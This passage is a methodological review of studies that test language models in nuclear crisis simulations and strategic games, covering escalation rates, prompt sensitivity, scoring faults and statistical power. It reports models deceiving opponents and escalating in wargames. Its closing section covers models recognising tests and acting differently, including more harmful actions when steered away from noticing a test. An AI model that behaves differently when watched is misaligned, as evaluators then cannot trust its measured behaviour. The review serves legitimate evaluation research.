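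Territory was the goal, but this wasn't always clear to the models. Payne assumed that players would pursue their state's security, with power or territory as possible proxies, but acknowledges that the code doesn't make this explicit. GPT-5.2 often described its objective as recovering ground while avoiding nuclear war. Some of its losses may reflect a different aim, although it also stayed restrained when it had identified that restraint was failing.

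### Whether deadlines reversed the ranking

Nine games were open-ended, with a limit of 40 turns. The other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, stated in the scenario. The table leaves out the games that models played against themselves.

| Games won | Open-ended | With a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| **GPT-5.2** | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

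Payne concludes that deadlines turned GPT-5.2 from an apparently passive player into a "calculated hawk", but the win rates alone are weaker evidence for this than they seem.

Claude won 8 of its 12 games. If deadlines made no difference, any six of the 12 would be equally likely to be the open-ended ones. Of the 924 ways to pick six games from 12, 28 contain only wins, which gives a probability of about 0.03. The opposite pattern, in which Claude wins every deadline game, is equally likely, so the two-sided p-value (Fisher's exact test) is about 0.06. For GPT-5.2, 15 of the 495 ways to pick four games from 12 contain no wins, and doubling 15/495 also gives about 0.06.

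These two p-values are not independent, because the same six games between Claude and GPT-5.2 contribute to both reversals. Claude won all three open-ended games and lost all three with a deadline. Those six games alone give a p-value of 0.10. GPT-5.2 also faced a different mix of opponents in the two conditions. It met Gemini, which had the worst record overall, in one of its four open-ended games and five of its eight deadline games.

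The main problem is that no scenario was played both with and without a deadline, and a larger sample wouldn't solve that. The open-ended games were about alliances and shifts in power. The deadline games included one scenario in which the enemy is about to launch a nuclear attack and success requires striking first. In another, defeat means the end of the regime, and the prompt includes the phrase "all options must be considered". Either scenario could make a model more willing to use nuclear weapons even without a deadline.

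Payne acknowledges this limitation but thinks the models' consistency across scenarios makes deadlines the likelier explanation. He also reports that GPT-5.2 held back in the first-strike scenario in early rounds without an enforced deadline. This is the right comparison, but he gives no win record for it. Playing every scenario both with and without a deadline would settle the question.

The evidence that GPT-5.2 behaved differently in the two sets of games is stronger, whatever the cause. It took an action numbered 450 or higher in one of six open-ended records and in all eight deadline games (Fisher's exact test, p of about 0.003). Two of the six open-ended records are the two sides of one game that GPT-5.2 played against itself, and counting that game once raises the p-value to about 0.007.

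### Accidents, signals and forecasts

Accidents also influenced the results. Whenever a model chose an action numbered 125 or higher, the simulation had a 5%, 10% or 15% chance of replacing it with one that was one to three steps higher, depending on whether the model had rated the risk of miscalculation as low, medium or high. Only the model that had the accident knew about it. Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games, and no model told its opponent that an escalation had been unintended.

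GPT-5.2 reached full nuclear war twice, both times by accident. It had chosen 950 in one game and 725 in the other, and the simulation raised both to 1,000. Some of the paper's footnotes record 1,000 as GPT-5.2's choice, but the main text explains the accidents. Both games ended on that turn with Gemini's defeat, so they account for two of GPT-5.2's six deadline wins. It might have won anyway, since even 725 is a very high action. Only Gemini chose 1,000 deliberately.

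Accidents also make deception harder to measure. Payne presents the game in which GPT-5.2 chose 725 as one where it built a reputation for restraint and then exploited it. On the last turn, GPT-5.2 chose the action it had signalled, and an accident in the simulation raised it to 1,000. The record shows a signal of 725 and an action of 1,000, which looks like a large deception. If the other records also show actions after accidents, some of the gaps that Payne counts as deception may be the result of accidents.

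Forecast accuracy doesn't depend on the victory rule, because Payne could compare each prediction with what the opponent did. Claude's predictions were off by 85 points on average, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. These averages depend on Payne's numbering, in which neighbouring actions can be 3 points apart or 150. The models also played different mixes of open-ended and deadline games. Still, forecasts are better evidence than wins of whether a model can anticipate its opponent's actions.

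Claude's forecasts were good on average, but it misjudged GPT-5.2 at a decisive point in one game. On turn 11 of 12, Claude led by 3.98 points and was close to winning outright. It recognised that desperation might push GPT-5.2 to escalate further, but predicted only a demonstration explosion. GPT-5.2 instead threatened Claude's cities and won.

### What the "95%" refers to

The best-known number from the tournament is the headline of King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), a press release. Payne uses the same percentage for two different findings:

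- In all 21 games, at least one side used nuclear signalling, such as announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration. In 95% of games, both sides did.
- In 95% of games, at least one side crossed the threshold for what Payne calls tactical nuclear use, meaning limited strikes rather than attacks on cities.

King's College London gives both figures but also says that crossing the tactical threshold was "less common" than signalling. This makes sense if one counts players instead of games. Claude crossed the threshold in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%, for a total of 32 out of a possible 42. Both sides must therefore have crossed it in 12 games, one side in eight, and neither in one.

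Even "use" may be slightly too strong, because the threshold covers every action numbered 450 or higher, including those at 850 and 950, which are threats. Payne reports three cases in which a state made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon.

Neither figure means that the models chose nuclear strikes 95% of the time. Excluding the last turn of each game, they chose an action of 450 or higher only 28 times, out of about 650 decisions in the whole tournament. A game counts towards the 95% if it includes even one such decision, however long the game is.

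### Whether models' games say anything about people

Critics have also questioned whether a game between models is a wargame. Panda and Reddie (2026) argue in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, an article for the national-security site War on the Rocks, that calling it one is a category error because wargames exist to study human judgement under pressure. No two states have fought a nuclear war with each other, so researchers put people in an imagined one, watch what they do and ask them why. On this view, a game between models provides data about models but little about how people would fight.

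Panda and Reddie also find it unsurprising that models escalate. The classic works on nuclear strategy concentrate on threats and resolve, and much less has been written about ending a nuclear war or accepting defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and their private doubts rarely reach the training data. This explanation is plausible, but Payne's results don't distinguish it from the simpler explanation that his rule rewards escalation. It also doesn't explain why three models that probably learned from many of the same texts played so differently.

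Payne argues that because models can play thousands of games, far more than people could, researchers could use them to look for weaknesses in deterrence arrangements or alliances. Researchers would first have to calibrate the models by establishing where they reason like people and where they don't. He also argues that governments will increasingly use AI in crises and need to know how it reasons, though he says nobody proposes letting models make nuclear decisions.

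Panda and Reddie accept that the games can teach researchers about models, and Payne accepts that models can't yet stand in for people without further checks. They still disagree about whether calibration could ever make models good enough substitutes. The tournament can't settle this, because no people played in it.

The category error matters little to someone judging the models themselves, since they want data about models. The point about training texts matters more, because if the rule rewards threats, a model that repeats the standard logic of threats will win, and so will a model that works out what its particular opponent will do.

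### Comparisons with human players

In 2024, Lamparth and colleagues made an early comparison of language models with national-security experts, using a simulated crisis between the United States and China that had no nuclear options. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports their finding that models' responses "can be more aggressive" than the experts' and change with the scenario. Payne describes the models more strongly, as "significantly more aggressive". The models tested are now several generations old.

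In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) compared six newer models with groups of students at American universities who had played four simulations, about the Arctic, Taiwan, the Middle East and a wildfire in the United States. Each group represented a country or organisation and chose one economic, one security and one political action from lists of three to six options. All the simulations except the wildfire had a second round. The models got the same background reading and options.

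In the first round, the models picked the same action as the students between 25% and 54% of the time, with Gemini and Claude the closest. In the second round, they agreed between 16% and 33% of the time. Picking at random from three to six options would match the students between 17% and 33% of the time, so no model clearly did better than guessing in the second round.

Solopova and colleagues suggest that models and people start from similar rules of thumb and then diverge as the situation becomes more complex. However, the wildfire simulation had the highest agreement of the four and no second round, so the average would fall in the second round even if agreement in the other three simulations stayed the same. With only 45 second-round decisions, the estimates are also imprecise.

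The study also can't show how much agreement to expect between two groups of students, because it compared each model with a single human choice per decision. The models agreed with each other only moderately, and adding the students' choices barely lowered the overall agreement (from 0.41 to 0.39 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

Solopova and colleagues point out that agreement doesn't measure the quality of a decision. The students were not experts, and a model that differed from them might have found a better or worse action. These simulations had no payoff to determine which.

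### The acting state and repeated runs

Jensen and colleagues tested nuclear decisions one at a time, with no opponent responding. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios. In 76 of them, a nuclear-armed state must choose among no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear force. The others are about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers produced 9,514 prompts by changing which state must decide and adding sentences to some prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times.

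The benchmark has no correct answers, so it measures tendencies rather than competence. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that threatened or used nuclear force ranged from 8% for Baidu's ERNIE to 23% for Zhipu's GLM. Nearly all of these were threats, and choices to use nuclear weapons made up less than 2% of every model's answers.

The models' answers depended heavily on which state was making the decision. Averaged across models, the share of nuclear answers was 31% for North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and about 10% for the United States in otherwise identical scenarios. This isn't necessarily bias, since a good adviser might also give different states different advice. Pakistan, for example, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. The researchers can't tell which differences are appropriate because they have no standard for good advice.

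Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike had a smaller effect. It raised the share of nuclear answers by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 points for GPT-5.2 and GLM. The other five models showed no significant change.

The models often gave different answers when only the order of the options changed. A model's five answers all agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts, and for 24% they included both nuclear and non-nuclear choices. If a model chooses a nuclear option 20% of the time on a prompt, five runs will include no nuclear choice about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). A single run will include none 80% of the time, so a tester who runs a crisis only once may mistake a chance result for the model's usual behavior.

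The fixed list of options was also a problem because it allowed only cooperation or refusal, while in a real negotiation the conditions are often the most important part of an offer. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of prompts, models chose it in 14 of 24 arms-control answers and proposed cooperating on certain conditions.

A model's behaviour in a crisis also did little to predict its other answers. Claude was among the least forceful models in the escalation scenarios, but it refused to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven models.

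### The language of the prompt

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tests whether the language of a prompt changes a model's decision. The model advises Alpha, which has nuclear weapons, in a contest for resources with Beta, which has none. Touchent scripted the first nine rounds, so the model decides only the last one. If Alpha launches, it destroys Beta and wins, and Beta cannot retaliate.

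Nine models faced three versions of this decision. In the "desperate" version, Alpha will lose unless it launches. In the "balanced" version, the two sides are evenly matched. In the "dominant" version, Alpha will win without launching. The table shows how often three of the models launched, out of 30 runs in each case.

| Launch rate (English / Japanese) | Desperate | Balanced | Dominant |
|---|---|---|---|
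| **Claude Opus 4.6** | 90% / 43% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6** | 97% / 90% | 93% / 17% | 40% / 0% |
| **GPT-5.2** | 100% / 100% | 100% / 93% | 100% / 97% |

Japanese also reduced launches by Gemini Pro 3.1 in the dominant version, from 53% to 13%. But in French and Portuguese, Gemini Pro launched every time, even when it was already winning. The five remaining models that usually launched in English, including GPT-5.2, changed little in Japanese.

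Touchent then varied the prompt language and the reasoning language separately, using Sonnet in the dominant version. With an English prompt, Sonnet launched 93% of the time when told to reason in English and 37% when told to reason in Japanese. With a Japanese prompt, the rates were 80% and 7%. The reasoning language had the larger effect. A poor translation of the prompt can't explain the drop from 93% to 37%, because the prompt was in English in both cases.

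But Sonnet had launched only 40% of the time with the original English prompt. Telling it to write its analysis in English, which it was presumably already doing, raised the rate to 93%, a change about as large as the effect of switching to Japanese. The results show that both the language and other details of the prompt could easily change Sonnet's decision.

The launch rate also can't serve as a score for competence. In the desperate version, Opus won about twice as often in English as in Japanese, because launching was the only way to win. The English results are therefore better than the Japanese ones when judged by wins, but worse when judged by escalation. In the dominant version, a launch gains nothing under the rules, so holding back spares a country without putting the player at a disadvantage.

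GPT-5.2 took part in all three of the nuclear tests described so far, which makes it possible to compare its behaviour under different rules:

| Test | What the rules reward | GPT-5.2's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| **Payne, open-ended** | More force than the opponent | Reached 450 or higher in 1 of 6 records |
| **Payne, with a deadline** | More force than the opponent, before time runs out | Reached 450 or higher in 8 of 8 games |
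| **Jensen and colleagues** | Nothing, because answers have no payoff | Used nuclear weapons in under 2% of answers |
| **Touchent, in English** | A launch, which guarantees victory | Launched in all 90 runs |

The rows measure different things, since a game gives a model many chances to escalate and a single question gives it one. The tests also differ in many ways besides their rules. Even so, someone who had seen only one of them could easily have described GPT-5.2 as reckless or as restrained, depending on which one it was.

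### Instructions that reduce escalation

If small changes can make a model more aggressive, they may also make it less aggressive. Elbaum and Panter (2025) tested this idea in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, using a wargame that Rivera and colleagues published in 2024. Copies of one model play eight nations for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions. A language model updates the state of the world after each day. Each action has an escalation score, from −2 for steps such as opening peace talks to 60 for nuclear escalation.

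Elbaum and Panter used Mistral-7B, a small open model, and ran each version of the game ten times. They first changed the temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks less probable words. Lowering it from 1 to almost 0 reduced the average escalation score from 6.37 to 3.33. When they left the temperature at 1 but asked each nation to write private thoughts about de-escalation before acting, the score fell to 2.76. Adding a 50-word summary of research on escalation lowered the score by only 8%.

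These results suggest that a user can make this model less aggressive with very little effort. Elbaum and Panter go further and call it premature to restrict language models in national security. One small model and one peaceful starting scenario are limited evidence for that conclusion, and the nations still escalated over the 14 days, though more slowly.

Elbaum and Panter acknowledge that the study also didn't measure whether the nations achieved their goals. A nation that gave its neighbours whatever they asked for could have scored very well. To find out whether the instruction improved strategy, a tester would also need to score how well the nations achieved their goals and include opponents that exploit restraint.

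### A model as the adversary

In most of these tests, models played each other or answered questions alone. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a November 2025 wargame in which a model played against people. George Mason University's National Security Institute had "ChatGPT 4.0", now an old model, play Russia against 15 NATO defence attachés and senior military representatives. The crisis began when a Russian drilling platform anchored in Norwegian waters near Svalbard. The game's five turns represented about a day.

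The prompt assigned weights to Russian institutions and priorities and included a penalty for escalation based on the risks of NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and unrest at home. Each turn, the model had to weigh these factors and produce one national decision. The attachés and outside experts on Russia then judged whether the model's behaviour was plausible.

They found much of it convincing. When Norway tried to board the platform, the model sent armed coast guard vessels, protested to the UN Security Council, banned Arctic crude exports and staged film footage that made the boarding look like aggression. The attachés disagreed about whether to keep pushing or hold back. Causing such disagreement among allies is a useful skill in an adversary, and Wolfe considers it a good reason to use models to test how well an alliance holds together.

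The experts also thought that the model played Russia too rationally. It never made a direct nuclear threat or did anything disproportionate. Payne's models did the opposite, but their rules gave territory to whoever escalated more, whereas Wolfe's prompt penalised escalation. Wolfe names this penalty as a likely cause of the model's caution, but it may not fully explain the difference, because the two studies also used different models, opponents and starting crises.

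A model that plays Russia implausibly may still be a good strategist. If the real leadership takes needless risks, a model that imitates it well should take them too, and a model that plays better will seem less realistic. The experts' complaint about volatility is therefore about how closely the model resembled Russia's leadership. Two of their other criticisms bear more directly on competence. Some participants felt that the model kept applying pressure whatever NATO did, although responding to the other side is central to strategy. Its actions also didn't always seem to serve a purpose, as when it proposed a UN conference on the Arctic environment with no clear connection to what Russia wanted.

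Wolfe recommends giving the model a defined objective at the start of the game, so that evaluators can judge whether its actions advance that objective, and not only whether it sounds like the Russian government. The designer would still have to choose the objective.

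## Checking that a score measures play

Even when the objective is clear, a score can reflect something other than the model's play. The software may have entered moves that the model never made, or the model may have faced weak opponents, drawn good cards or known the game from its training data. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) found several such faults in their own earlier results.

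In one study, researchers had seven language models play 1,855 games of five kinds: a bluffing game, a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with messages, a word-matching game, a clue-giving game and, as a control, a sealed-bid auction. The first version of their paper reported that the models' bluffing approached its equilibrium rate and that models good at judging a partner's confidence were bad at bluffing. The researchers withdrew both claims after checking the same transcripts more carefully.

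### Valid replies

A tester should first check that the model made the moves in the record. Pechon-Elkins and Chun had limited each reply to 1,024 tokens, including any hidden reasoning before the visible answer. Some models spent the whole limit on reasoning and returned nothing. The parser, the part of the harness that reads replies, then entered a fixed move without any warning. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 had the most replies of this kind:

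| | Move entered for an unusable reply | Share of Kimi K2's moves |
|---|---|---|
| **Bluffing game** | Claim the lowest number | 99.5% |
| **Prisoner's Dilemma** | Defect | 78% |
| **Auction** | Bid half of the item's value | 88.8% |

The fault also affected 86% of GPT-5-mini's moves in the bluffing game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Kimi K2 seemed to cooperate at first and then defect more and more, which the first version of the paper described as strategic timing. In the auction, the default bid of half the item's value is also the equilibrium bid, so a model that rarely answered looked like an expert bidder.

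These false moves also distorted the scores of models that had answered properly. In the bluffing game, wins over opponents that weren't answering raised the other models' Elo ratings by 43 to 176 points. (A 50-point lead means winning about 57% of games.) Only four models had enough valid moves in both the bluffing game and the clue-giving game. Pechon-Elkins and Chun found a correlation of −0.98 between these models' ratings in the two games when they included the false moves, but −0.36 when they used only valid games. With four models, even a perfect correlation has a p-value of 0.083, so the data can't show whether the two skills trade off.

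Reasons to suspect this fault include empty replies, replies that stop at the length limit, one move repeated many times, and an unusually extreme style of play. The tester should keep the raw replies, compare them with the recorded moves, and report the share of valid moves for each model in each game. Excluding the invalid moves can introduce a new bias, because a model may run out of tokens mainly in difficult positions. It is better to raise the limit and rerun the games.

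A tester may reasonably count a failure to answer against a model, as long as readers can see how often it happens. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a public platform where models play chess, poker and Werewolf, a game of hidden roles. A model that makes an illegal chess move gets three more attempts and loses the game if all three fail. The best Gemini model needed fewer than 0.2 retries per game, while DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 consistently needed more than five. The weaker models' chess ratings therefore partly reflect trouble keeping track of the board.

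### Correct rules and solution

The harness also has to run the game the tester describes, and any solution must be for that game. In the bluffing game, each player privately receives a number from 1 to 6 and claims to have that number or a higher one. The higher claim earns 3 points, and a tie earns each player 1. Each player also decides in advance how high the other's claim must be before they challenge it. A challenger who catches a bluff gains 4 points, and the bluffer loses 4. A challenger who makes a false accusation loses 2 points, and the other player gains 2.

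Suppose that a claim is a bluff with probability p. The expected gain from challenging it is

4p − 2(1 − p) = 6p − 2

which is zero when p = 1/3. A challenger should accept the claim if p is lower and challenge it if p is higher. If players sometimes challenge a claim and sometimes accept it in equilibrium, they must be indifferent between the two, so that claim must be a bluff exactly a third of the time.

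Pechon-Elkins and Chun used a solver to find an equilibrium that meets this condition. A player with a 1 claims 5 or 6 with equal probability, a player with a 2 claims 3 or 4 with equal probability, and everyone else is honest. The probability that a player has a 6 and claims 6 is 1/6, and the probability that a player has a 1 and claims 6 is 1/6 × 1/2 = 1/12. A claim of 6 is therefore a bluff with probability (1/12) / (1/12 + 1/6) = 1/3, as required.

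In this equilibrium, players with a 1 or a 2 always bluff, so the overall bluff rate is 1/3. But Pechon-Elkins and Chun measured bluffing only among players with a 3 or lower, for whom the equilibrium rate is 2/3. The target in their first version was 0.340, which they derived from payoffs the harness didn't use.

In the last two rounds, the bluff rate among valid replies was 0.515, well above the target. But the parser had entered an honest move for every empty reply, which lowered the recorded rate to 0.344 and made the models seem to have reached the target almost exactly.

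A tester can catch a wrong solution by calculating its exploitability under the payoffs in the harness's code. The corrected equilibrium has an exploitability of zero, but an opponent could gain about 1.05 extra points a round against the strategy behind the 0.340 target. Equilibrium play in this game earns 1.375.

Pechon-Elkins and Chun found other mismatches. They had described the Prisoner's Dilemma as having a random length with a known maximum, but the harness always ran 15 rounds and didn't tell the models when the game would end. The argument for defecting in every round therefore didn't apply, because it depends on a known last round. The word-matching game gave both players the same score, so it could never show that one was better.

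Prompts can also leave out a rule. *Legal Is Not Good* (Lucca, 2026) tested small models on hexfolk, a strategy game written for the study. In pilot games, 150 of the 239 illegal moves were attempts to train a unit in an occupied city. The prompt hadn't said this was illegal, so Lucca added the rule before the main test.

### Simple baselines

A tester also needs to know what score a player with little or no skill would get. In hexfolk, two players expand across an island of hexagonal tiles, collecting income, buying units and capturing cities. A player wins by taking the enemy capital or having the higher score after 30 rounds. Lucca wrote down the research questions and expected answers before the test games. One opponent chose randomly among the legal moves, and another followed a few fixed priorities, such as capturing a city whenever possible.

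When the models wrote their moves as free text, about 98% of their decisions were invalid, and they won no games against either opponent. Lucca then had them pick from a numbered list of legal moves, which eliminated invalid moves. With the list, Llama 3.1 8B won 41 of 50 games against the free-text version of itself and drew four. Without a baseline, these wins would have looked like a large gain in strategic skill.

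However, both models still did worse than random play. Lucca had expected them to beat it.

| Choosing only among legal moves | Wins | Draws | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3.1 8B against random play** | 5 | 8 | 37 |
| **Ministral 3B against random play** | 1 | 2 | 47 |
| **Each model against the fixed priorities** | 0 | 0 | 50 |

One likely reason is that the models ended their turns too soon. Against the random player, Llama took 0.9 other actions per turn and Ministral took 0.4, while the random player took 2.8. But this can't be the full explanation, because Qwen 2.5 7B took 2.7 actions per turn in a separate run and still didn't clearly beat random play, with 15 wins, 15 draws and 20 losses.

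The option to end the turn had always come last in the list. To test whether this mattered, Lucca shuffled the list for Qwen and a local copy of Llama. Neither did better than random play with the shuffled list, and Llama still chose the first option about 62% of the time, when choosing uniformly at random would have picked it 22% of the time.

These results apply to small, cheap models, and Lucca didn't test any frontier models. The results show that testers shouldn't treat legal moves as evidence of skill. The fixed priorities are a useful second baseline because they beat random play in 98% of games without calling a model. A simple rule also did well in the six-party negotiations described earlier.

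Explanations of a model's play need baselines as well. In their first version, Pechon-Elkins and Chun used quantal response equilibrium, a theory in which players choose better actions more often but not always. The probability of action a is proportional to exp(λU(a)), where U(a) is its expected payoff. When λ is 0, the player chooses randomly, and as λ grows, the player chooses the best response more consistently. Doubling every payoff halves the fitted λ even if play doesn't change, so λ alone doesn't measure rationality.

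They later compared this theory with a baseline that assumes each model bluffs at one fixed rate, whatever number it has. On games not used for fitting, the fixed rate predicted bluffing at least as well as either the theory or the equilibrium. Claude Haiku bluffed more often with a 3 than with a 1, the opposite of the equilibrium pattern. A good fit to a theory of strategic reasoning is therefore weak evidence of such reasoning until the tester has checked a simpler explanation.

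### Seats and luck

A player can win because of where it sits or which cards it gets. In Diplomacy, playing France instead of Russia helped a player far more than Cicero's messages did. Roles also matter in Werewolf, where two of the eight players are secretly werewolves and the others try to identify them and vote them out. When Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues had the same model play every role, the villagers' side won 73.4% of games under the standard rules. They changed the rules to make the game fairer, which reduced the villagers' win rate to 56.7%, and they also rated the models separately in each role.

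In two-player games, the simplest way to control for any advantage from seating is to play each starting position twice, with the players swapping seats. Lucca did this for every hexfolk map and reported that the first seat won 51.5% of decided games between the non-model players, close to the 50% expected if seats made no difference. In Game Arena's chess matches, each model plays White in half of its games against each opponent.

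### The number of games

Balanced seats remove a systematic advantage, but the tester still needs enough games. For two nearly equal players in a game without draws, a win rate from n independent games has a standard error of about 0.5/√n. Suppose that one player's true win rate is 55%, and the tester wants an 80% chance of distinguishing it from 50% in a two-sided test at the 5% level. The gap of 0.05 must equal 1.96 standard errors to pass the test, plus another 0.84 to pass it 80% of the time:

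n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × 0.5 / 0.05)² = 28² = 784

So the tester needs about 780 games. The formula divides by the gap and squares the result, so telling 60% from 50% takes only about a quarter as many.

Swapping seats can reduce the number of games needed if luck in the deal strongly affects who wins. Suppose two equal players each win once in 80% of swapped pairs, because whoever holds the better cards usually wins. In the other 20%, one player wins both games. Each player's average result over a pair then has a standard deviation of √(0.2 × 0.5²) ≈ 0.224, compared with 0.354 for two unrelated games. The tester needs (2.8 × 0.224 / 0.05)² ≈ 157 pairs, or 314 games.

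Pairing multiplies the number of games needed for a given precision by about 1 + ρ, where ρ is the correlation between a player's two results in a pair. Here ρ is −0.6, because a player who gets good cards in one game gets bad cards in the other. If the deal hardly affects the result, ρ is close to zero and pairing saves almost no games.

In Game Arena's poker matches, each pair of models plays 10,000 deals twice, swapping seats for the second play, for a total of 20,000 hands. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues say this greatly reduces the effect of luck but don't say by how much. The two plays of a deal can develop differently, because the models see the earlier hands in each 100-hand episode and can adapt to their opponents.

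Hands in the same episode are not independent, so Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues calculated confidence intervals by resampling whole episodes, of which there are 200 for each pair of models. GPT-5.2 won 47 big blinds (the larger of poker's two forced bets) per 100 hands, with a 95% interval of 40 to 54. The next two models, o3 and Grok 4, won 30 (22 to 38) and 27 (15 to 39). GPT-5.2 is clearly first, but the intervals for o3 and Grok 4 overlap too much to rank one above the other.

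Each pair of models played only 40 games of chess, far too few to detect a 55% win rate in one pairing. The results are still informative because each rating combines a model's games against every opponent, and some of the differences in rating are very large. Gemini 3 Pro is rated 1325, while DeepSeek V3.2, which sets the bottom of the scale, is rated zero. But Gemini 3 Pro's 28-point lead over Gemini 3 Flash, rated 1297, is small compared with the uncertainty intervals, which extend about 100 points either way.

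Small samples can also produce cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. When Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues repeatedly drew 1,000 games from their Werewolf data, they found an average of 2.048 cycles. With samples of 31,472 games, the size of the full dataset, the average was 0.047. A cycle in a small tournament may therefore be due to chance, although real cycles are possible when each strategy is good against a different opponent.

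Pechon-Elkins and Chun calculate that detecting a 50-point Elo lead from one pairing would take at least 356 games, but they had only 10 to 18 per pairing. Combining each model's games against all opponents gave them more than 100 games per model. Even so, the ratings had a median standard deviation of 40 points. Claude Haiku's 45-point lead over GPT-4o-mini in the bluffing game is therefore too uncertain to show that Haiku is the better player.

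### The wording of the prompt

Running more games makes a result more precise only for the prompt tested. Changing the scenario or deadline may change a model's choices in a crisis simulation, and describing the same payoffs differently can change its play in an abstract game. Pechon-Elkins and Chun described the bluffing game in three ways and had two models each play against itself. The table shows how often the models bluffed when their number was 3 or lower.

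| Description of the game | GPT-4o-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrative about claims and challenges** | 0.079 | 0.588 |
| **Formal description of the rules** | 0.674 | 0.589 |
| **Payoffs with little explanation** | 0.650 | 0.577 |

Haiku seems far more willing to bluff than GPT-4o-mini with the narrative prompt. With the formal prompt, GPT-4o-mini bluffs slightly more often, but each rate has a standard error of about 0.05, so the difference could be due to chance. A tester who used only the narrative prompt would have reported a difference in character between the models that the other two prompts don't support.

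The cause isn't clear. Only the narrative prompt used the word "bluff" and gave an example of bluffing. The other two prompts showed the exact range of claims available in each round, which made it more obvious that a player could bluff. Separating these effects would require changing one feature at a time.

The first version of the paper reported a bluff rate of zero for both models under both new descriptions because the analysis code looked for the moves in a field that these transcripts didn't have, and treated the missing data as a rate of zero. When a rate is exactly zero, a tester should check how many moves it was calculated from.

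Wording can also add a moral judgement without changing the payoffs. One Prisoner's Dilemma prompt reproduced in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) offers the usual choice between cooperating and defecting, while another replaces defecting with "Exploit the other person for personal gain." *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) compares neutral, moral and risk-based wordings of one payoff table and finds significant differences in cooperation and payoffs earned for some pairs of wordings.

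Changes that add no information usually matter less, but not always. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) tested 12 open-weight models on familiar economic games. Changes only to how the information was presented affected behaviour in 8 of 71 comparisons, while changes to the content, such as moral wording or a new persona, affected it in 56 of 111. But one presentation change, swapping the order of the two actions, lowered one model's cooperation by 58 percentage points.

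The size of the payoffs can change how a model plays, even though multiplying every payoff by 100 leaves the best responses and equilibria unchanged. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) reports that larger payoffs moved most models further from standard strategies for the repeated game. A tester should therefore run several wordings, orders and payoff scales, and report how much the score varies.

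### Familiar games

A model that has read about a game may repeat a well-known answer without working out which choice has the best payoff. Changing the names and story makes the game harder to recognise, but it doesn't always show whether the model worked out its answer or remembered it, because the remembered answer is still correct. Bin Tareaf therefore also changed the payoffs so that the familiar answer no longer had the best payoff.

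In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide 100 points and the other accepts or rejects. Normally both get nothing after a rejection, so a responder who cares only about points should accept any positive offer. In Bin Tareaf's version, the responder gets 40 points for rejecting, so the same responder should reject offers below 40 and accept offers above 40.

The same model usually plays both sides, so if it always offers 50 points, the tester never sees how it responds to an offer of 30. Bin Tareaf solved this by giving every responder the same offers, from 10 to 50 points, 20 times each. Of the 12 models, only the one trained to reason set its threshold for accepting offers where the payoffs required. Two others moved theirs part of the way, two moved theirs in the wrong direction, and three never developed a threshold. A total rejection rate wouldn't have distinguished these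 cases.

The result doesn't establish that training in reasoning solves the problem, because only one model had that training. A model that failed may also have misunderstood the new rule rather than repeated something it had read. Bin Tareaf also asked the models, outside the game, to name the experiment from its instructions. This can show whether a model recognises the game, but not whether the memory affects its choices.

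Game Arena includes a milder check. Its chess models strongly preferred one opening, the Sicilian Defence, so Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues ran another set of games from 20 openings. The ranking hardly changed, which suggests it didn't depend on knowing one opening well. But all 20 openings are popular, so the models may have known them too. A model can rely less on memory in a new game such as hexfolk, or in one generated for the test, though hexfolk still borrows ideas from published games.

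### Awareness of being tested

A model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested, and there is evidence that models often can. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a linear probe could separate test prompts from ordinary ones using the internal activations of all six models studied. Given one prompt of each kind, the best probe for each model would identify the test prompt more than 70% of the time. As with the probes of beliefs about opponents, this doesn't show that the models use the information.

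Some evidence suggests that recognising a test can affect a model's behaviour. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from saying that it was in a test. The steering made the model more likely to take harmful actions in some scenarios designed to tempt it into misbehaving. In the paper's own tests, models very rarely mentioned being tested, but they may have recognised the tests more often than they mentioned them.

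None of these experiments measured game scores, so they don't show whether awareness makes a model play better or worse. A model playing a matrix game almost certainly recognizes that the situation is artificial, but we don't know whether it would choose the same way if it believed the money was real. Even a realistic prompt may not convince a model that a crisis simulation is real. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, points out that some high-stakes tasks are inherently suspicious because people are unlikely to be using models for them yet.

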